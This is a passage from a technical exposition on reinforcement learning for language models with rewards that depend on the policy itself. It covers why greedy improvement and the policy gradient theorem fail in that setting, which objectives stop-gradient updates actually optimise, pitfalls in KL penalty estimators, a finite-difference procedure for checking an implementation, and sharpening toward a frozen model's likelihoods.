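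Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy, to show that the best policy can be deterministic and still fail the test. A player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. A predictor who knows the player's policy has already decided what to put in the closed box. If $p$ is the probability that the player takes only the closed box, the average reward is $10p$ for taking only that box and $10p+5$ for taking both. Always taking only the closed box gets 10, the highest average reward of any policy, but under the rewards this policy brings about, taking both would get 15. The only policy that passes the test is always to take both, which gets 5.

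### Greedy improvement can lower value

At $\theta=1/4$, policy iteration switches to $b$, because the reward is 0.55 for $b$ and 0.45 for $a$. After the switch, the reward for $b$ is 0.5, so the step lowers the expected reward from 0.525 to 0.5.

A common proof that greedy steps are safe applies the new policy's one-step lookahead repeatedly. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, uses this argument for policies that are greedy with respect to the optimal values. The first lookahead doesn't lower any value, so neither do later ones, and the sequence converges to the new policy's value. Every lookahead must use the same reward. If that is the old policy's reward, the sequence converges to what the new policy would earn under the old reward, which is 0.55 in the example. The proof correctly concludes that 0.55 is at least 0.525, but the new policy never earns 0.55 because adopting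 it changes the reward.

To compare what the two policies really earn, write $r_\pi$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ brings about and $V^{\pi'}_{\pi}$ for the value of following $\pi'$ while the reward stays at $r_\pi$. A policy's actual value is then $V^\pi_\pi$. Assume that the transition probabilities are fixed, as they are for a language model, where the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. The change in actual value splits into two parts:

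$$V^{\pi'}_{\pi'}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}=\big(V^{\pi'}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}\big)+\big(V^{\pi'}_{\pi'}-V^{\pi'}_{\pi}\big).$$

The first bracket compares two policies under one reward, so the ordinary performance difference lemma applies. The second compares two rewards under one policy. The occupancy measure is the same in both of its terms, so the difference is the change in reward, weighted by that measure and divided by $1-\gamma$. Adding the two gives

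$$V^{\pi'}_{\pi'}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi'}(s,a)\Big[A^{\pi}_{\pi}(s,a)+r_{\pi'}(s,a)-r_{\pi}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $A^\pi_\pi$ is the old policy's advantage under its own reward. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove this formula with a further term for transition probabilities that change with the policy.

In the example, the new policy always takes $b$. The advantage of $b$ under the old policy was $0.55-0.525=0.025$, and its reward changes by $0.5-0.55=-0.05$. The sum is $-0.025$, which matches the fall in expected reward from 0.525 to 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss in discounted return is ten times as large.

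The same step can also raise value. At $\theta=0.6$, the policy's expected reward is 0.476 and the reward for $b$ is 0.62, so the advantage of $b$ is 0.144. Switching entirely to $b$ lowers the reward for $b$ by 0.12, so value rises by 0.024. In this problem, the switch raises value when $\theta$ is above 0.5 and lowers it when $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Since $b$ has a positive advantage in both cases, the advantages alone cannot distinguish them.

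Taking smaller steps does not help either. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.2 and the learner lowers it to 0.19 because $b$ has the higher reward. The advantage term is $0.0008$ and the reward term is $-0.00124$, for a net loss of 0.00044. If the learner moves only to 0.199, the terms are about $0.00008$ and $-0.00012$. For small steps, both terms are proportional to the step size, so the reward term still outweighs the advantage term.

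Limiting how fast the reward changes with the policy also limits the error. Basu and colleagues assume that the total change in rewards is at most $L_r$ times the largest change in any action probability. Under this assumption, using the ordinary lemma to compare a policy with the best one gives an error of at most $2\sqrt2\,L_r/(1-\gamma)$ times the average Hellinger distance between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. This bound is loose. For the policy that always takes $b$, it is about 0.41, while the actual error is 0.025.

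The bound is useless for a log-likelihood reward because no finite $L_r$ exists. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 increases its log-likelihood by 0.69, as much as raising the probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Learners based on action values may never settle

A Q-learning agent usually favours the action with the highest estimated value. If the reward depends on the policy, there may be no policy for the agent to settle on.

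In a problem with two actions and the reward $-\log\pi(a)$, the reward is higher for actions the policy rarely takes. The expected reward is the policy's entropy, so the best policy is uniform, with an expected reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.9 to the action that looks best and 0.1 to the other, for exploration.

The learner starts with action probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$. The first action's reward is $-\log 0.9=0.11$ and the second's is $-\log 0.1=2.30$, so the learner switches to $(0.1, 0.9)$. Recomputing the rewards now swaps them, so the learner switches back. If it recomputes them after every switch, it alternates forever.

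Each switch appears to improve the expected reward by 1.76 under the old rewards, but the resulting change in the rewards lowers it by 1.76, so it stays at 0.33. With a fixed reward, a learner must explore less and less for its own behaviour to become optimal. Here, exploring less reduces the expected reward. At $(0.99, 0.01)$, the learner still switches every time, and the expected reward is only 0.06.

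The learner's average behaviour is also misleading. Over a long run it takes each action half the time, as the uniform policy would, but it never follows that policy.

The problem comes from combining this reward with greedy steps. With small enough gradient steps, a softmax policy trained on the same reward approaches the uniform policy. The reward-gradient term averages to zero when the reward is a logarithm of the policy's own probability, as it does for the KL penalty.

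Bell and colleagues prove a related result for a problem they call Death in Damascus. A traveller chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the probability that the policy gives it. Surviving earns a reward of 10, so a city's expected reward falls as the policy chooses it more often. A learner that always favours one city but explores the other infinitely often cannot converge, because the only policy it could converge to chooses both equally often.

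This follows from a more general theorem. Suppose a learner's value estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, and its probability of choosing the action with the highest estimated value approaches 1. If its policy converges, the limit must be "ratifiable", meaning that it takes only actions that are best under the rewards it produces. In the example from Mandal and colleagues, the only ratifiable policy is always to take $b$, so if such a learner converges, it ends up at 0.5 and not at 0.525.

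Bell and colleagues also tested softmax learners, which choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with the actions' estimated values. In a version of Death in Damascus where the best policy picks one city two-thirds of the time, these learners reliably found that policy as long as they became greedy slowly enough. But the same paper describes a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. The uniform policy is ratifiable in this problem, but near it the learning rule pushes the action probabilities further apart.

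Even the long-run frequencies of the actions may never converge. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's policy, with a reward of 1 for a win and $-10$ for a loss, the learners kept cycling through the moves, taking longer and longer each time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the frequencies never converge in this game.

### A zero gradient no longer guarantees the best policy

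The policy gradient theorem leaves out the term for the reward's gradient because that term is zero when the reward is fixed. The term can be nonzero when the reward depends on the policy, so a learner that treats its reward as constant can compute a gradient of zero when the true gradient is not zero.

This happens at $\theta=0$, where both actions have a reward of 0.5. If the rewards are fixed at these values, no change of policy increases the expected reward. But the slope of the actual expected reward, $0.2-0.8\theta$, is 0.2 at $\theta=0$, so taking $a$ slightly more often would increase it.

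The gradient domination result of Agarwal and colleagues would imply that always taking $b$ is optimal. With one state, the mismatch coefficient is 1, and the largest first-order gain is 0, so the policy should fall short of the best by at most 0. It actually falls short by 0.025. The proof applies the performance difference lemma as if the current policy and the optimal one both earned the current policy's rewards. The optimal policy earns 0.525 under its own rewards but only $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.5=0.5$ under those of the policy that always takes $b$.

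The bound does show that no other policy would do better if the rewards stayed as they are, which is the defining property of a performatively stable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) uses the performance difference lemma this way, within the decision process that one policy brings about. Any other policy evaluated there "does not receive its own performative effect", so the comparison is valid but cannot show that the first policy has the highest value when each policy is evaluated under its own rewards.

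Including the reward-gradient term doesn't make the theorem hold either. Suppose the reward is $\log\pi(a)$, again with two actions. Under the uniform policy, both actions earn $-0.69$, and by symmetry the full gradient is zero for a softmax policy. Yet this policy has the lowest possible expected reward, while one that always takes the same action earns 0.

### The formula for the optimal policy becomes circular

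For a fixed reward with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, because it makes the divergence zero in the objective $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Making the divergence zero is the best choice only because $Z$ and $\pi^*$ are the same for every $\pi$. When the reward depends on the policy, both change with $\pi$, so a policy that makes the divergence zero may also make $\log Z$ smaller.

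In the two-action example, let the reference policy be uniform and $\beta=0.1$. The rewards under the reference policy are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, so the formula gives $a$ a probability of 0.12. When the rewards are recomputed under this supposedly optimal policy, its expected reward minus the penalty is 0.485, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by the reference policy that training started from.

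Repeating the calculation leads to a policy that satisfies the formula with its own rewards, at $\theta=0.26$. It scores 0.513 after the penalty, slightly below the highest possible score of 0.517, at $\theta=0.34$. The policy is the best response to the rewards it produces, but the formula doesn't account for how changing the policy would change those rewards.

### Evaluating a single policy still works

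Once the policy is held still, its reward is an ordinary table of numbers. As Basu and colleagues note, the usual equation for action values still holds:

$$Q^\pi_\pi(s,a)=r_\pi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi_\pi(s').$$

The value $V^\pi_\pi(s')$ is the average of $Q^\pi_\pi(s',a')$ over the policy's own actions. With the policy fixed, the Bellman equations for $Q^\pi_\pi$ are linear, with one equation and one unknown for each state and action. They have exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The operator for evaluating one policy is also still a contraction, because every application uses the same $r_\pi$.

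For the two-action problem with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\theta=1/4$, the value satisfies $V=0.525+0.9V$, so it is 5.25. The action values are then $0.45+0.9\times5.25=5.175$ for $a$ and $0.55+0.9\times5.25=5.275$ for $b$. These are the correct expected returns for taking one action and then continuing with the same policy, with the rewards fixed at their $\theta=1/4$ values. The errors in the earlier examples came only from using such action values to predict the value of a different policy.

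A value function exists for every fixed policy under a self-generated reward, because the reward scores each answer or each step and those scores can be added up. Zhang and colleagues appear to contradict this when they write that the value function is not even well defined for a general utility, but their objective assigns one number to a whole occupancy measure without dividing it among the steps.

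All the rewards in an evaluation must come from the same parameters. If a developer stores answers with their log-likelihood rewards and reuses them in later updates, answers stored at different times will have scores from different versions of the model, and the average score won't describe any one version. Rescoring the stored answers with the current parameters corrects the rewards. The answers themselves still come from older policies and may need reweighting, as they would with a fixed reward.

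Because evaluation still works, one can compare two policies by evaluating each under its own rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies directly instead of only learning action values. In the two-action example, this comparison correctly ranks $\theta=1/4$ above always taking $b$. But it ranks only the policies someone has evaluated, whereas with a fixed reward one can use the Bellman equation to prove that no better policy exists.

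## Working out which objective the update increases

A gradient step on a policy-dependent reward can increase something other than the expected reward. To find out what it increases, we need the full gradient of expected reward and the part of it that the training code follows.

### The two terms of the gradient

The gradient of expected reward has two terms, which we can now write as averages over the policy's own answers:

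$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{policy-gradient term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)]}_{\text{reward-gradient term}}.$$

Korbak and colleagues derive this for language models, but the result is older. Baxter and Bartlett note the extra term in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001) and credit Marbach and Tsitsiklis with considering rewards that depend on the learner's parameters in 1998.

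Common training code computes only the policy-gradient term. It can't differentiate through the sampling of an answer, so it differentiates the substitute $\mathrm{sg}(r_\theta(y))\log\pi_\theta(y)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator. The derivative is $r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$.

Developers sometimes apply a stop-gradient to the reward on purpose. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) gives an answer a higher reward when the gradient it produces in the current model is smaller, and the stop-gradient means the code doesn't have to differentiate a gradient. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention the choice. It gives only the policy-gradient term as the gradient of expected reward, though it later describes rewards computed from the model's own certainty.

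The earlier model has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and one softmax parameter each. The table shows the derivative with respect to the first answer's parameter. A positive value means that a step makes the first answer more likely.

| Reward | Policy-gradient term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi(y)$ | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| $\pi(y)$ | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| $\frac1T\log\pi(y)$, with lengths of 1 and 2 tokens | −0.013 | 0.107 |
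| Negative token entropy, one-token answers | 0 | 0.097 |
| Self-certainty, one-token answers | 0 | 0.100 |
| $P(y)/\pi(y)$, with $P=(3,1)$ | 0.600 | 0 |

### Rewards that depend on the answer's own probability

For the log-likelihood reward, the expected reward is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the negative entropy. The reward-gradient term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The usual update, which omits this term, is therefore the exact gradient of the negative entropy, and it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

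The KL penalty is harmless for the same reason: its reward-gradient term is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, so the stop-gradient loses nothing.

If the reward is $\pi_\theta(y)$ itself, as in the RLSC method of Li and colleagues, the expected reward is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)^2$. Its gradient is $2\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, half of which comes from the change in the sampling probabilities and half from the change in the reward. An update that treats the reward as a constant includes only the first half, so it points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. Doubling the learning rate would fix this, unless the developers add a KL penalty. The update then increases $\frac12\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)^2-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the penalty has twice the intended weight relative to the reward.

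More generally, suppose the reward for an answer depends on $\theta$ only through that answer's own probability, so that $r_\theta(y)=f_y(\pi_\theta(y))$. Then the policy-gradient term $\sum_y f_y(\pi_\theta(y))\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$ is the exact gradient of $\sum_y F_y(\pi_\theta(y))$, where $F_y$ is any function whose derivative is $f_y$. For example, $f(u)=u$ gives $F(u)=u^2/2$, which is where the factor of $1/2$ comes from.

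Applied to the length-normalised log-likelihood, the rule shows that the update increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y)-1}{T(y)}\Big],$$

where $T(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The expected reward has no $-1$. The dropped term is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, a push towards shorter answers, and it is zero only if the policy's average of $1/T$ doesn't change. In the table, the first answer has one token and the second has two. The full gradient favours the first, but the update makes it slightly less likely.

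For long answers the difference is usually small. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-likelihood of $-31.6$, so subtracting 1 changes its score by about 3%.

### Matching a target distribution

The reward $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ separates the update from the expected reward completely. $P$ assigns a positive weight to every answer that we want the model to produce. The weights need not add up to 1; call their sum $Z$ and the normalised target $p=P/Z$. If the policy gives some probability to everything that $P$ does, the expected reward is

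$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\sum_y P(y)=Z.$$

This is the same for every such policy, so the true gradient is zero. The policy-gradient term is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=-Z\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

so the update trains the model to match the target.

With weights of 3 and 1, the target probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. When the policy's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the rewards are 5 and 2.5, and the expected reward is 4. The update makes the first answer more likely until its probability is 0.75. Both rewards are then 4, so the expected reward is still 4. A developer watching the average reward would see no progress even though the training was working. If the policy gave the second answer no probability at all, the expected reward would be 3, and the model would never sample that answer.

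This method, distributional policy gradients, has a sound objective, but Korbak and colleagues say explicitly that it does not maximise its average "reward". The method can express goals that a fixed reward for single texts cannot, such as having half of all generated texts mention women. Because $Z$ doesn't change during training, they could estimate it from samples collected at any stage and subtract it from the reward to reduce noise. In their experiments, the subtraction made training more stable with small batches.

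Maximising a KL-penalised reward can also be read as distribution matching. When the reward $r$ is fixed, it is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the target $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This holds even when the model can't represent the target exactly. The developer sets the target only indirectly, by choosing $r$ and $\beta$.

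The two methods minimise the divergence in opposite directions. Both have the target as their optimum if the model can represent it, but otherwise they may settle on different policies. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the target, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ allows the policy to give zero probability to parts of the target.

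### Token entropy, self-certainty and votes

EM-RL has two versions, one that uses log-likelihood as the reward and one that uses negative token entropy. Both have the same expected reward, because the expected sum of the token entropies equals the entropy of the whole answer. Their updates still differ because of the stop-gradient.

With one-token answers, both answers receive the same entropy reward, $-0.67$, because it is computed from the distribution and not from the token drawn. The update is therefore zero on average, and the entire gradient is in the term that the code drops. The same is true of self-certainty.

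With longer answers, the update does have an effect. Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the first is A, the model gives the two options for the second probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1; if the first is B, it gives each option 0.5. The entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, so the update makes A more likely. If each distribution has its own parameters, the update doesn't change either second-token distribution, whereas the full gradient would also sharpen the one after A.

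This agrees with the one-step analysis by He and colleagues, who find that an update moves probability towards whole answers made of confidently predicted tokens. In a neural network the distributions share parameters, so making such answers more likely may sharpen other distributions too.

In the two-token example, the update isn't the gradient of any function, so we can't describe the training as maximising anything. For a true gradient, the effect of parameter $j$ on the update to parameter $i$ must equal the effect of $i$ on the update to $j$. Here the update to the first-token parameters depends on the second-token parameters, through the entropies, while the expected update to the second-token parameters is always zero. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call steps of this kind "a recipe for instability", though nothing unstable happens in this example,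 where A becomes more and more likely.

Under majority voting, the update follows the gradient of the expected reward for any number of votes and answers, apart from ties. With three votes, for example, the expected rewards for the two answers are 0.84 and 0.64, so the derivative of the update is $0.24\times(0.84-0.64)=0.048$. The expected reward is 0.76, and its full derivative is also 0.048. The two agree because the expected reward is the largest group's expected share of the votes, and adding a vote for an answer enlarges that group only if the answer is in the majority.

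### The log-likelihood of a reference answer

For the reference-answer reward $\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$, where $z$ is the model's reasoning, the gradient of expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\big].$$

The policy-gradient term makes helpful reasoning more likely. The reward-gradient term trains the model to produce the reference answer $a^\star$ after the reasoning it has sampled, as in ordinary supervised learning. This term averaged to zero when the reward was the log-likelihood of an answer sampled from the policy, but it doesn't here because $a^\star$ comes from the dataset.

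A stop-gradient on the whole reward would remove this supervised part. The model would still learn which reasoning helps it predict the answer, but any improvement in how well it predicts the answer from given reasoning would come only through shared parameters.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, show what the full gradient increases. The model's overall probability of giving the reference answer is its average over all possible reasoning. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

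$$\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_z[\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z[\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward, so following the full gradient increases a lower bound on the answer's marginal log-likelihood. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the model's distribution over reasoning to its posterior, which is the same distribution reweighted by the answer's probability given each piece of reasoning.

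Suppose the model chooses equally often between two pieces of reasoning, after which it gives the reference answer with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The overall probability of the reference answer is 0.5, and its logarithm is $-0.69$. The expected reward is the average of the two log-probabilities, $-1.20$. Given the reference answer, the posterior probabilities of the two pieces of reasoning are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from equal probabilities to these is 0.51, which equals the difference between $-0.69$ and $-1.20$.

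Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, narrows the gap by using several samples inside the logarithm. In the example, the bound rises to $-0.95$ with two samples and approaches $-0.69$ as the number of samples grows.

When the reward is the probability itself rather than its logarithm, as in VeriFree, the supervised term for each sample is weighted by $\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$. For the two pieces of reasoning above, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, whereas the log-likelihood reward weights both by 1. Keeping both terms gives the exact gradient of the probability of producing $a^\star$. Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected this probability to be too small to learn from when answers are long, and their training runs confirmed this.

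Methods differ in which parts of the gradient they keep. According to Yang and colleagues, JEPO, VeriFree and the log-likelihood method of Kwiatkowski and colleagues all train on the reference answer, while VR-CLI, a method for story writing, trains only the reasoning. VR-CLI computes the reward with a frozen story generator, so its reward-gradient term is zero anyway.

Subtracting a baseline can also cause an error if it is applied to the supervised term. It is safe in the policy-gradient term because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ averages to zero, but the supervised gradient does not average to zero. VeriFree therefore subtracts the other samples' average reward from the weight on the reasoning and leaves the weight on the answer unchanged.

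Some methods stop the gradient in only part of the reward. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the log-likelihood of the reference answer, and stops the gradient only in the log-likelihood before the step. If the values before and after the step both kept their gradients, the supervised terms would cancel between neighbouring steps, leaving terms that make the answer more likely after the last step and less likely before the first. With the stop-gradient, every step adds a term that makes the answer more likely.

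### When code keeps the wrong term of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is harmless when the code subtracts $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ from the reward. Many implementations instead add an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiate it, which leaves out the policy-gradient term that accounts for how $\theta$ changes the samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this omission in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models.

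Three estimates are common. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

On average, $K_1$ and $K_3$ equal the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while $K_2$ only approximates it. But of the three, only $K_2$ gives the correct gradient when differentiated. Tang and Munos show that differentiating $K_1$ gives zero on average, so the penalty adds only noise. Differentiating $K_3$ gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the two distributions swapped.

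Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the penalty's gradient for the first answer's parameter. If the gradient is positive, the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the results of Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Penalty gradient (correct: 0.161) | Training runs |
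|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | reward | 0.161 | stable |
| $K_1$ | loss | 0 | unstable |
| $K_2$ | loss | 0.161 | not tested |
| $K_3$ | reward | −0.139 | collapse |
| $K_3$ | loss | 0.300 | stable |

With $K_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The estimate is 1.61 for the rare answer and 0.07 for the common one, so the code penalises the rare answer more and makes it even rarer. Shah and colleagues found that this setting led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

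Training can be stable even when the gradient is wrong. $K_3$ in the loss trained smoothly, but $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. For Qwen with a penalty weight of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

The error matters more when the policy moves far from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that using $K_3$ in the loss gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence to using the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model started far from its target, and training with $K_3$ in the loss made little progress.

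They found another error in code that adds up a loss for each token. Choosing a token affects the divergence at later tokens, and separate token losses omit that effect even when each has the correct gradient for its own token. Including this effect made the imitation faster.

Later work supports $K_2$ in the loss. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which covers language models that don't generate text strictly left to right, only $K_2$ gave stable and effective training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses stop-gradients to build a loss with the value of $K_3$ and the derivative of $K_2$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) instead derives an unbiased, lower-noise estimate of the gradient.

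### Checking an implementation

One can find most of these errors by comparing the code's gradient with finite differences on a problem small enough to solve exactly:

1. Build a policy whose possible answers can all be listed. Tang and Munos used 100 answers; Shah and colleagues used binary sequences and a model with two parameters. Include answers of different lengths if the reward divides by length, and answers of at least two tokens if it scores each token.
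2. For each parameter, add a small number $\varepsilon$, recompute every probability and every reward, and calculate the expected reward exactly. Do the same after subtracting $\varepsilon$, then divide the difference by $2\varepsilon$. This gives the full gradient.
3. Repeat step 2 with the rewards held at their original values. This gives the policy-gradient term alone.
4. Run the training code's own loss on each answer, weight the resulting gradients by the answers' probabilities, and add them up. Reverse the sign if the code minimises its loss. For rewards that depend on a group of samples, average over groups instead.

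For the reward $\pi_\theta(y)$ in the two-answer model, step 2 gives 0.096 and step 3 gives 0.048. If step 4 also gives 0.048, the code uses a stop-gradient and drops a nonzero term. One can then guess which objective the update increases and test the guess with finite differences. For the reward $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the guess would be $\sum_y P(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Its derivative is 0.6, which matches the update in the first table.

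If the code matches neither gradient, the cause may be the KL penalty or the reward scaling. Starting with the reward alone, using samples from the current policy, and then adding the other parts one at a time helps find the cause. None of the four settings that Shah and colleagues tested has the correct gradient when the samples come from an older policy.

The comparison needs several random parameter settings, because when both answers have probability 0.5, the gradients for $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_\theta(y)$ are all zero and a faulty update would pass. If the code can only sample answers, the comparison also needs enough samples. The standard error is about 0.002 with 10,000 samples, which is small enough to tell 0.048 from 0.096 easily, but about 0.07 with 10, which is too large.

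Scaling the update can change the objective even when the reward is fixed. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model samples $N$ answers, of which $K$ are correct, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is summed over the correct ones. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the success probability $p$. Dividing by $K$ instead gives the gradient of an approximation to $\log p$ that improves as $N$ grows. For a question with $p=0.1$, dividing by $K$ makes the expected update 1.9 times as large as dividing by $N$ when there are two samples, and the ratio approaches 10 as $N$ grows. The ratio is larger when $p$ is smaller, so hard questions get more weight.

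## Rewards taken from a frozen copy of the model

A reward computed from a frozen copy of the model is fixed, so the standard theorems apply as they would with an answer key. Here the reward is the log-likelihood under the frozen copy $\pi_0$, $\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. Some bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. Shifting and rescaling the log-likelihoods puts them in that range if there are finitely many answers, all with positive probability.

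The theorems guarantee optimality only for the reward $\log\pi_0$. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest probability under the original model, whether or not it is correct.

### The optimum is a power of the original model

If developers add a KL penalty towards the same copy, substituting $r=\log\pi_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_0$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

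$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_0(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula. Training to the optimum raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales. This raises the ratio between any two answers' probabilities to the same power, so the ranking of the answers never changes, and a weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) only widens the ratios.

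Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct. At $\beta=1$ the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives the new probabilities, 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

| $\beta$ | Exponent | First answer | Second answer (correct) | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
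| before training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

At $\beta=1$, optimisation raises the expected reward minus the penalty from $-1.03$ to $-0.97$, the highest value any policy can reach, but accuracy falls from 30% to 23.7%.

At this value of $\beta$, an answer gains probability only if it starts above 0.38, the chance that two independent samples from the original model agree. An answer that isn't the most likely one can also gain probability. With starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.345, so the second answer rises to 0.355 at exponent 2, but it falls to 0.337 at exponent 4. As $\beta$ shrinks further, the probability of every answer except the most likely one goes to zero.

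The formula applies to whole answers, including their reasoning and wording. Suppose a model reaches the correct result with probability 0.6, spread evenly over six different solutions, and a wrong result with probability 0.4, always in the same words. At $\beta=1$ the probability of the correct result falls to 0.27, although a majority vote would have picked it.

Sharpening whole answers also differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power and renormalises at every token. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-token example. The first token is $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ with probability 0.4. After $a$, one token has probability 0.9, and after $b$, two tokens have probability 0.5 each. At exponent 2, the total probability of answers starting with $b$ is 0.308 when the temperature is lowered.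 It is only 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened, because no single answer starting with $b$ is very likely.

### Learning to give the most likely answer

Training on a model's own likelihoods adds no information, so Huang and colleagues explain any improvement as computational. Scoring a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so a model can rank answers well and still rarely produce the one it ranks highest. Training can do this search in advance, making the model more likely to produce that answer.

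A model is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because choosing the most likely token at each step then produces that answer.

The cost depends on how often the base model already produces its most likely answer $y^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

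$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

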